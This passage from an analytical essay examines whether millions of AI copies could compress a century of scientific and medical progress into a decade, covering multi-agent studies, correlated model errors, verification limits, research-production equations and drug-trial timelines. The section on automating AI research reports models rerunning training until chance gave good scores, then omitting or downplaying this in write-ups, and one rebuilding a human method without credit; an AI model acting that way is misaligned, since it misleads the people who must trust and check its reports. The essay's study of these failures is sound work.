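The theoretical support they offer for the tenfold figure has a bigger problem. In the main text they say that doubling the effective computing power used in training, which counts better methods as well as more chips, roughly halves the cost of running a model with the same ability. But under one of the two relationships in their footnote, halving the running cost takes four times the effective computing power. By that rule, a tenfold increase in effective computing power makes models only about three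 times as efficient to run, and the population of copies grows about eightfold a year. The price data are better evidence than either rule, and they support the higher number, though prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

Even eightfold growth a year is far faster than the roughly 4% annual growth in human research effort. Suppose AI now contributes 1% as much to research as humans do. With 25-fold annual growth, it would contribute a quarter as much as humans after one year and more than six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact multiple. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training and AI doesn't accelerate its own development, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human research effort.

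Their estimate also leaves out some gains. Companies can use more computing power to run smarter models, and ten smarter copies may be worth more than a thousand mediocre ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that much recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, which suggests that companies have used much of the improvement to get better models rather than more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that improvements made after a model's main training could raise their figure from 25 to 75.

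The weakest step in the argument is the one from copies to research. If the copies can't do some necessary part of research, running 25 times as many won't get that part done. Even where they can do the work, adding more researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns.

### Do the copies make a team?

Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that the copies could work together as colleagues do. Copies differ from colleagues in some ways that help them work together and others that hinder it.

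A laboratory can spend a year finding the right specialist, whereas a company can start a thousand copies of an AI model as soon as it has the chips to run them. Each copy starts with everything the model learned in training, so a copy working on proteins can read the notes of a copy working on statistics without first learning statistics. The company can also improve every copy at once by replacing the model. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could pool what they learn on the job and so pick up missing skills much faster than people.

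That last advantage is still mostly in the future. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) points out that a model's knowledge is fixed when its training ends. If one copy discovers that a method fails, it has to write this down where the others will find it, or each of them will have to discover it separately. A copy can also process only a limited amount of text at once. On a long project it has to replace earlier text with summaries, and the next copy may need a detail that the summary left out.

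Coordination also takes effort. A group of 10 has 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. Human organisations deal with this by appointing managers and dividing the work so that most people rarely need to talk to one another. AI teams can do the same if the work can be divided.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents talking among themselves, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 180 configurations, using models from three families on four sets of tasks, and kept the tools and token budgets the same.

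A team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions separately. But every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks in which each step depended on the one before. By the researchers' measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. Once a single agent could do about 45% of a set of tasks alone, adding teammates tended to help little or make results worse.

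The equal budgets make it a fair test of teamwork, but they also remove the main attraction of having millions of copies, which is that they can use far more tokens than one agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a test without that restriction. A lead agent that delegated to several assistants beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own research tasks. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a related web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. So a team may often be just a practical way to use more tokens on a problem than one copy's memory allows.

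Two AI agents can do worse than one when their work overlaps. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on more than 600 tasks taken from real software projects. Each agent had to add its own feature to the same program, and the features could clash if the agents didn't plan together. On average, pairs succeeded 30% less often than one agent that added both features. The agents could message each other, but many messages were vague or came too late, and some agents didn't do what they had said they would.

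Those experiments used models that are now old, and a benchmark of short tasks is weak evidence of how agents would do on a month-long project. Newer swarms have had some striking successes, such as the discovery of an unknown enzyme system by about 950 agents. But nobody has published a comparison with a single agent on the same budget, so it is hard to tell how much the teamwork added.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

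The best-documented large project by a team of agents is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on shared code with no manager. Each agent claimed a job by putting a text file in a shared folder, so the others chose something else. In two weeks, they wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of a difficult set of tests.

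At first the work divided well because hundreds of small tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents reached Linux, which is a single huge job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so while this lasted they were no better than one agent.

Carlini got round this with GCC, a compiler that people had spent decades perfecting. He had GCC compile most of Linux and left a random selection of files to the new compiler. If the result failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in those files, so different agents could look for different bugs. A person who understood the problem devised this division of labour, and it relied on a finished version of what the agents were building, which most research doesn't have.

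The compiler relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end of development, new features often broke old ones. Still, $20,000 would pay a good programmer for only a few weeks, and in that time few could write a C compiler that can compile Linux.

### The same mistake a million times

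Copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots, so they are less useful for checking each other than people are. When 16 people hit the same bug, some of them will usually misdiagnose it in different ways.

Suppose five advisers each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, and asking five was a waste. The same holds for numerical estimates. When n advisers have errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth only as much as

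n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.3, ten advisers are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a million are worth 3.3.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies and had different designs.

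Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that a model judging other models gives higher marks to those that resemble it, even after accounting for their quality. If stronger models continue to converge, AI checkers will be most likely to miss errors made by other strong models.

The harm from shared blind spots depends on what the copies are for. If a million copies vote on whether a drug is safe, their verdict is worth little more than that of a handful, and a wrong vote could put a dangerous drug on sale. When copies search for a proof, only one needs to succeed, as long as something else can recognise a correct proof. If each of 100 copies had an independent 1% chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The real chance is lower because copies tend to try the same approaches,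 but a failed search does little harm.

### Who checks the work?

If copies are poor at checking one another, people have to do it, and the number of people is limited. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the economy around this limit. They distinguish the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, from the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. As automation gets cheaper and verification doesn't, AI can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

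Catalini and colleagues sort work into four kinds. AI can safely take over work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check. People keep work that is hard to automate but easy to check. A third kind is hard both to automate and to check. The fourth kind is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and it is dangerous because a company that skips the checking saves money and leaves others to bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people become experts by first doing the routine work that AI takes over.

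Their model is theoretical and they don't test it with data, but some simple figures are consistent with it. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 if an engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. If an engineer then spends 15 minutes checking GPT-5's answer, the check costs $12.50 to $25, more than GPT-5's debugging. Making the model ten times cheaper would only lower the total from $13.50–$35 to $12.60–$26.

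Or take the 29 million copies from the worked example. If each finished one piece of work a day and a person needed an hour to check it, the checking would occupy about 3.6 million people full time. That is more than a third of the world's researchers, who would have to give up their own research to do it. (The hour is invented. Refereeing a difficult paper can take weeks.)

People already rely on work they haven't fully checked. Employers trust workers with good records and look at a sample of what they do. Insurers pay for some mistakes, and Catalini and colleagues expect insurance for the work of AI agents to become a large business. Sampling works less well with copies of a model. One engineer's strange misconception affects only that engineer's work, but a model's misconception affects the work of every copy, and a sample may easily miss it if it shows up only in rare cases.

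The theory fits mathematics badly. Catalini and colleagues say biology limits verification, but fatigue does not limit Lean when it verifies a formal proof, and the costs of finding and verifying the proof both fall with the price of computing. Proof checkers got through the Riemann proof within a day, which no team of human referees could have done in a lifetime. Lean also works well against shared blind spots, because it applies fixed rules and shares no training with the model that wrote the proof.

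Even when Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the intended claim. For a famous conjecture, this may mean reading only a page or two, however long the proof is. Understanding why the result is true is a much bigger job, and Lean's confirmation doesn't help with it.

Software lies somewhere between mathematics and ordinary work. Carlini couldn't have read 100,000 lines of code carefully in two weeks. Instead, he put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. That is human verification too, but he had to do it only once, and the same tests would have worked as well for 1,600 agents as for 16. More copies produce more finished work when people can build a check like that. But if someone has to judge every result individually, as with a freelance design or a legal opinion, the number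 of useful copies depends on how many competent judges there are and how fast they can read.

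## Would far more research effort produce a century of discoveries in a decade?

Suppose that millions of copies could do good research and that people could check it. The pace of discovery would still rise by less than the amount of research, because researchers duplicate one another's work and because later ideas are usually harder to find than earlier ones. Economists describe both effects with the idea production function, an equation that the growth economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Written for the pace of progress, it is:

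g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists infer A from results such as crop yields or the performance of computer chips.
- g is the yearly growth rate of A, in other words the pace of progress.
- S is research effort.
- λ (lambda) shows how much of any extra effort survives duplication. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.41 times the pace.
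- β (beta) shows how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort gives half the pace each time A doubles.
- θ (theta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the loss from duplication the "stepping-on-toes effect" and the growing difficulty the "fishing-out effect". The best-known evidence for fishing out is a 2020 study of several industries by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that steady progress takes an ever-larger research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

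### What a tenfold pace would take

Suppose research effort, S, has grown by 4% a year, just enough to keep g constant. To make g ten times as high, S^λ has to rise tenfold, so effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ). That factor is 10 if λ is 1, and 100 if λ is 0.5.

After the jump, ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to hold the new pace. If growth is continuous, that multiplies effort by a further 55 (e⁴) over ten years, as much as a century of growth at 4% would. By the end of the decade, effort has to be about 550 times today's level if λ is 1, and about 5,500 times if λ is 0.5.

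β has dropped out of the answer. The faster ideas get harder to find, the slower the pace that 4% growth can sustain, and the less a century at that pace amounts to.

Even 5,500 is small next to MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they write that if AI improves at only half its current rate, its research effort could still overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade, or about fourfold a year. If AI effort starts level with human effort and grows at that rate, the equation gives a century of progress in about five and a half years with λ at 1, and in nearly eight years with λ at 0.5. A century of progress takes more than a decade only if λ is below about a third.

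So the arithmetic favours them by a wide margin, but the equation may not apply. At 4% a year, research effort takes 35 years to quadruple. Nobody has data on what happens when it quadruples in one year, and an exponent fitted to slow growth may not hold at that speed. The calculation also assumes that a unit of AI effort can replace a unit of human effort in every part of research.

Copies of one model could well duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they tend to try the same approaches. Evidence from scientists who use AI is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews Hao and co-authors' study of papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. The adopters may have been more productive to begin with, and more papers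 don't necessarily mean more discoveries. But Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew research towards proteins whose structure nobody had known. A narrowing of 4.63% is far too small to suggest a λ below a third, though these scientists were people using AI tools, and the work of a million copies of one model might overlap much more.

I find a different gap in the equation more worrying than duplication, and it concerns what S stood for in the past.

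When a university hired another chemist, it usually paid for more laboratory space and materials too, so research effort and equipment grew together. Running another copy of an AI model adds research effort without adding laboratory space or materials.

### When experiments can't keep up

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes a share p of the working time k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

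speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Suppose a ten-month project consists of eight months of reading, planning and analysis and two months of waiting for an experiment. If AI does the eight months of thinking ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes two months, which is only five times as fast. The experiment has become a weak link, a necessary step that stays slow and limits the speed of the whole project.

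| Share of time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

By this formula, even a millionfold increase in thinking can't make research ten times faster unless AI speeds up the tasks that take up more than 90% of research time.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep working the same way, which they probably wouldn't. If AI let a team do almost unlimited thinking, the team could run thousands of simulations to choose one good experiment, and could get more out of old data. It could also run experiments side by side if it could pay for the equipment. But if the extra thinking produced ten times as many hypotheses for the same number of laboratories, most of the hypotheses would have to wait to be tested.

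A lot therefore depends on whether slow experiments set a firm ceiling or only a drag. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a formula of the second kind that Ryan Greenblatt suggested for AI research:

pace = (researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Under one formula, with computing power fixed, ten times the work gives about 3.5 times the pace, and the pace has no upper limit. A millionfold increase in work would make research about 2,000 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up the tasks that take 90% of research time, the same increase would make research only ten times faster. Both formulas look reasonable for modest speed-ups, so observing them can't easily show which formula is right.

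### AI research as a test case

AI already does a large part of AI research, so that field is the obvious place to look for evidence. It is also a favourable case, because the experiments run on computers, many finish within days and produce a score, and a company with enough money can buy more chips.

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval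 from 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when the data include models from other laboratories. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. The redactions make it especially hard for outsiders to judge how much Amdahl's law limits the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential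 RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

A doubling is also a long way from tenfold, and it may have taken a great deal of extra work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
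2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary increase may be about ten times.

Cotra compares the last figure to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees informally report a similar gain, of about twelvefold, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumption that experiments and work matter equally, and she had not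 seen the unredacted report.

If ten times the work doubles the pace of discovery, and the same relationship holds further up, a tenfold pace would take roughly 2,000 times the work. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows that a millionfold increase in research effort could still compress a century of progress into a decade despite steeply diminishing returns, unless there is a firm ceiling on the pace.

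Kwa's analysis contains some evidence against a firm ceiling, at least for one part of the job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and their other work had to stay in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers would have time for only twice as much other work. An eightfold rise is therefore impossible under a firm ceiling, unless much of the new code is padding. Kwa allows for padding by dividing by 1.83, a rough correction for wordier code, which still leaves a rise of 4.4 times.

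He concludes that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. His simplest model gives a figure of 2.83, which under Greenblatt's formula would multiply the overall pace of research by about 1.77. These estimates date from July and assume that AI helps only with code, so they don't contradict Cotra's.

The result doesn't carry over easily to other sciences. Coding and planning are both desk work, and a researcher can partly substitute one for the other. Planning is a poorer substitute for growing cells or building a telescope. A doubling in AI research is therefore better read as an optimistic benchmark for laboratory science than as a forecast.

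### Faster work without new ideas

AI has been much less successful at inventing a method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a new way of improving a model after its main training, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI measured their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

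On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the slowdown. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People had to check everything, which used up some of the time the models were supposed to save.

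Coming up with the idea was evidently only part of the difficulty, because newer models that probably knew the human method from their training still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

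One target and a handful of models are a small sample, but a separate study had a similar outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions before them rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's doubling. A team works faster if AI builds and runs the experiments that people think of, even if AI never contributes a good idea. Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was mostly in engineering and much less in research judgement. In that case, by Amdahl's law, human judgement limits the overall speedup just as a slow experiment does.

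The failures don't rule out AI inventing things in other fields, since it has found new arguments in mathematics, where a program can check each step. The models' habit of fishing for lucky results is a worse sign for experimental science, because measurements in biology are often noisy too, and repeating an experiment to check a suspicious result can take weeks.

### When progress feeds on itself

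The calculation for a century of discoveries in a decade takes the growth of AI research effort as given, but that growth could accelerate if AI improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI alone can keep it going, without growth in people, chips or any other outside input.

Ord explains the simplest condition using a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). Suppose AI can already do AI research as well as people can, and let A stand for how efficiently it uses computing power. Research effort is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of S in the idea production function gives:

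g = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With the number of chips fixed, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement then adds more research effort than the growing difficulty of ideas takes away. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work.

For example, take the invented values of 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for β. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 23%, so each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take about another 4.3 years, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the equation could describe a period of very fast growth before some other limit takes over.

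That model starts with AI that can do every research task. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) allows for some tasks that AI still can't do, and finds that AI has to quickly become both more efficient in its use of chips, which provides more copies, and capable of a growing share of the tasks. More copies alone eventually stop helping because they can't do the remaining tasks, while greater capability alone spreads a fixed number of copies over more tasks.

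Tadepalli estimates the returns to research effort for capability and efficiency. A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the capability or efficiency in question. His estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, and by Amdahl's law a shortage of them would limit the overall speedup.

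Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the acceleration in AI research to be self-sustaining, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the acceleration was not self-sustaining in September 2026, though they think the productivity gain per point has been rising. METR's later finding of a doubled pace doesn't overturn this, because Anthropic was also adding chips and the test assumes a fixed number of chips.

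Ord points out that the time needed to get from one model to the next also limits growth. If that time can't fall below, say, three months, a decade has room for only 40 generations. Each could be far better than the last, but growth could never become infinite. Shortening the cycle would mean designing, training and testing models ever faster, and computers need time for all of that.

A burst of AI progress that ended after a few large improvements, or steady growth in chips, might provide enough research effort for a century of progress in ten years, without infinite growth or even a self-sustaining acceleration. But to help other sciences, the improvements must be useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from broad ones that help across the economy. AI companies could rapidly accelerate narrow capabilities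 and still have models that are little better at identifying which of two hundred proteins causes a disease.

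## What would have to speed up in medicine?

Amodei's tenfold prediction is about biology and medicine, and he argues for it in more detail than for anything else in his essay. He thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of biology's progress. Most of them are broad tools for measuring living systems or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR. Amodei believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

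Amodei's evidence is that a tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. The successful projects were often cheap, and other scientists had often thought them unpromising. Amodei also thinks that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once.

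Some of this evidence has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets better students and more money, which makes a second more likely. Delays also look more avoidable in hindsight, when we know which odd finding in bacteria was worth pursuing. But the CRISPR example supports Amodei's argument well, because the necessary facts were already in print. Models trained on nearly everything published have recently done well in mathematics by matching known tools to new problems.

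Even if Amodei is right that tools drive more than half of progress in biology, the rest might not speed up with them. If tools drive half of all progress and arrive ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, biology advances 5.5 times as fast. Amodei argues that everything else mostly follows from the tools, but it can follow slowly. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators did not approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023.

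Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because researchers need some minimum number of rounds of experiments to learn what nobody can deduce. They can run many experiments at once, but each round depends on the results of the one before.

### From target to patient

Most new drugs begin with a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and test the best candidates in cells and animals. Trials in people follow in three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. Phase I looks for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000.

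No single source covers every stage, so the table below combines several. The durations of the stages before human trials come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, and those for trials and review come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which uses data from 2011 to 2020. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the historical success rates for Phases I and II. The Phase III rate comes from *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to Amodei by Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials.

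| Stage | Average years | Share of drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4.5 | few |
| Animal and other laboratory tests | 1.0 | few |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | about 40% |
| Phase III | 3.3 | about 58% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 | most |
| Total | 16.0 | |

At the middle of the Phase I range, about 12 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, close to the one in ten that Teslo gives. *Six decades of evidence* puts the failure rate between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s, and biological causes account for about 77% of the failures with a reported reason.

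If AI made all the thinking instant, it would at most remove the 4.5 years of discovery, although much of that is laboratory work, and the regulator's 1.3 years. The remaining tests and trials would still take 10.2 years, so by Amdahl's law each drug would arrive only about 1.6 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole process to take 1.6 years, which is impossible unless the trials get much shorter.

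Clinical development hasn't been getting shorter. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), it took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells health data, blames slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between trials.

AI saved about three years in the early development of rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, but the human trials are taking about as long as usual. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the drug's target and to design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. Phase I began in 2021 and Phase III in September 2026, with the main results expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. If all goes well, approval could come around 2030, roughly nine years after the first trial began.

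Yet patients in rentosertib's Phase II trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, and those in Phase III will take it for a year, about 15 months of treatment in total. Most of the nine years is therefore spent on other things, such as finding patients, preparing the next trial, raising money and analysing results. Better organisation could remove a lot of that time, so trials now take much longer than biology requires.

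### Shorter waits and more drugs at once

Medicine could advance ten times faster without any single drug arriving ten times sooner. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials each year, ten times as many would eventually come out of them. But Amodei's prediction covers only five to ten years, so the time drugs spend in trials matters a great deal.

Suppose powerful AI immediately multiplies the number of good candidates by ten, and each then needs D years of tests, trials and review. For D years, approvals continue at the old rate. After that, they come ten times as often. The total after a decade, measured in years of progress at the old pace, is:

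D + 10 × (10 − D)

If D is 10.2 years, the decade ends before any of the extra drugs arrive. If D is one year, the decade brings 91 years of progress. It brings at least 50, the lower end of Amodei's range, only if D is about five and a half years or less. This calculation counts all approvals equally, so it undervalues a decade that produces cures instead of drugs that add a few months of life.

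It also assumes that ten times as many trials could run, which would need many more patients, doctors and hospitals. The median trial already took more than 16 months to enrol its patients in 2025, and IQVIA attributes much of the recent increase in enrolment time to the number of cancer trials. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma, needs 1,572 people for its two Phase III trials. The first participant received the drug in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

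Better drugs would only partly solve this problem. At the success rates in the table, about 21 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III, and 12 succeed there. If AI designed only drugs that worked, all 100 would need a Phase III trial. There would be about eight times as many successes, but also almost five times as many Phase III trials, which are the largest.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

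By October 2026 the FDA had not yet fully approved a single drug that AI had found or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In its two main trials, around 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. It also cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for an approved drug of the same type, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027.

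Zasocitinib probably doesn't count as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics identified it in 2020 by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and the target was already well known. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company's head of research wouldn't call it the first AI-approved drug.

The best-known count of success rates for AI-discovered drugs is by Jayatunga and co-authors. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that in their count, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I, or about 87%, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II. The Phase I rate is well above the historical range, while the Phase II rate is ordinary. More recently, IQVIA also found a good Phase I success rate, 75%, for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years.

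*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, for example whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Even a perfect molecule will fail if it targets the wrong protein, and there is no sign in the numbers so far that AI picks better proteins than people do.

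Those numbers are small, so four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves. Even the Phase I advantage may have little to do with AI, because many of the programmes targeted well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. If the advantage is real and success rates in the later phases stay the same, about 20 drugs in 100 would get through all three phases instead of 12, which would be valuable but far short of a tenfold improvement.

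Several AI drugs have already failed. Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that development of DSP-1181 ended after Phase I even though the drug seemed safe. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial.

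However, most of this record comes from older AI. A drug that reaches Phase III in 2026 typically began with software from around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Because of this delay, nobody will know for years how well today's models choose targets, unless trials speed up.

### Missing knowledge about people

Biologists have reason to doubt that better models alone will fix the Phase II problem. Teslo points out that drug-design systems learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Good human data come from trials, especially small early ones in which researchers measure many things at once. So AI needs the human data from faster trials before it can design drugs that might make trials less necessary.

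Biologists have gaps in their knowledge of even single cells. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to Amodei, McCarty notes that even *E. coli*, the most-studied bacterium, has hundreds of genes with unknown functions. If a researcher moves a plant gene into *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the cell will make a working protein. When scientists deleted the gene for an important protein called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal. McCarty hopes for a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough to replace many experiments, but thinks building one will first require far better measurements of real cells.

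Laboratory work is slow too. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose team spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there.

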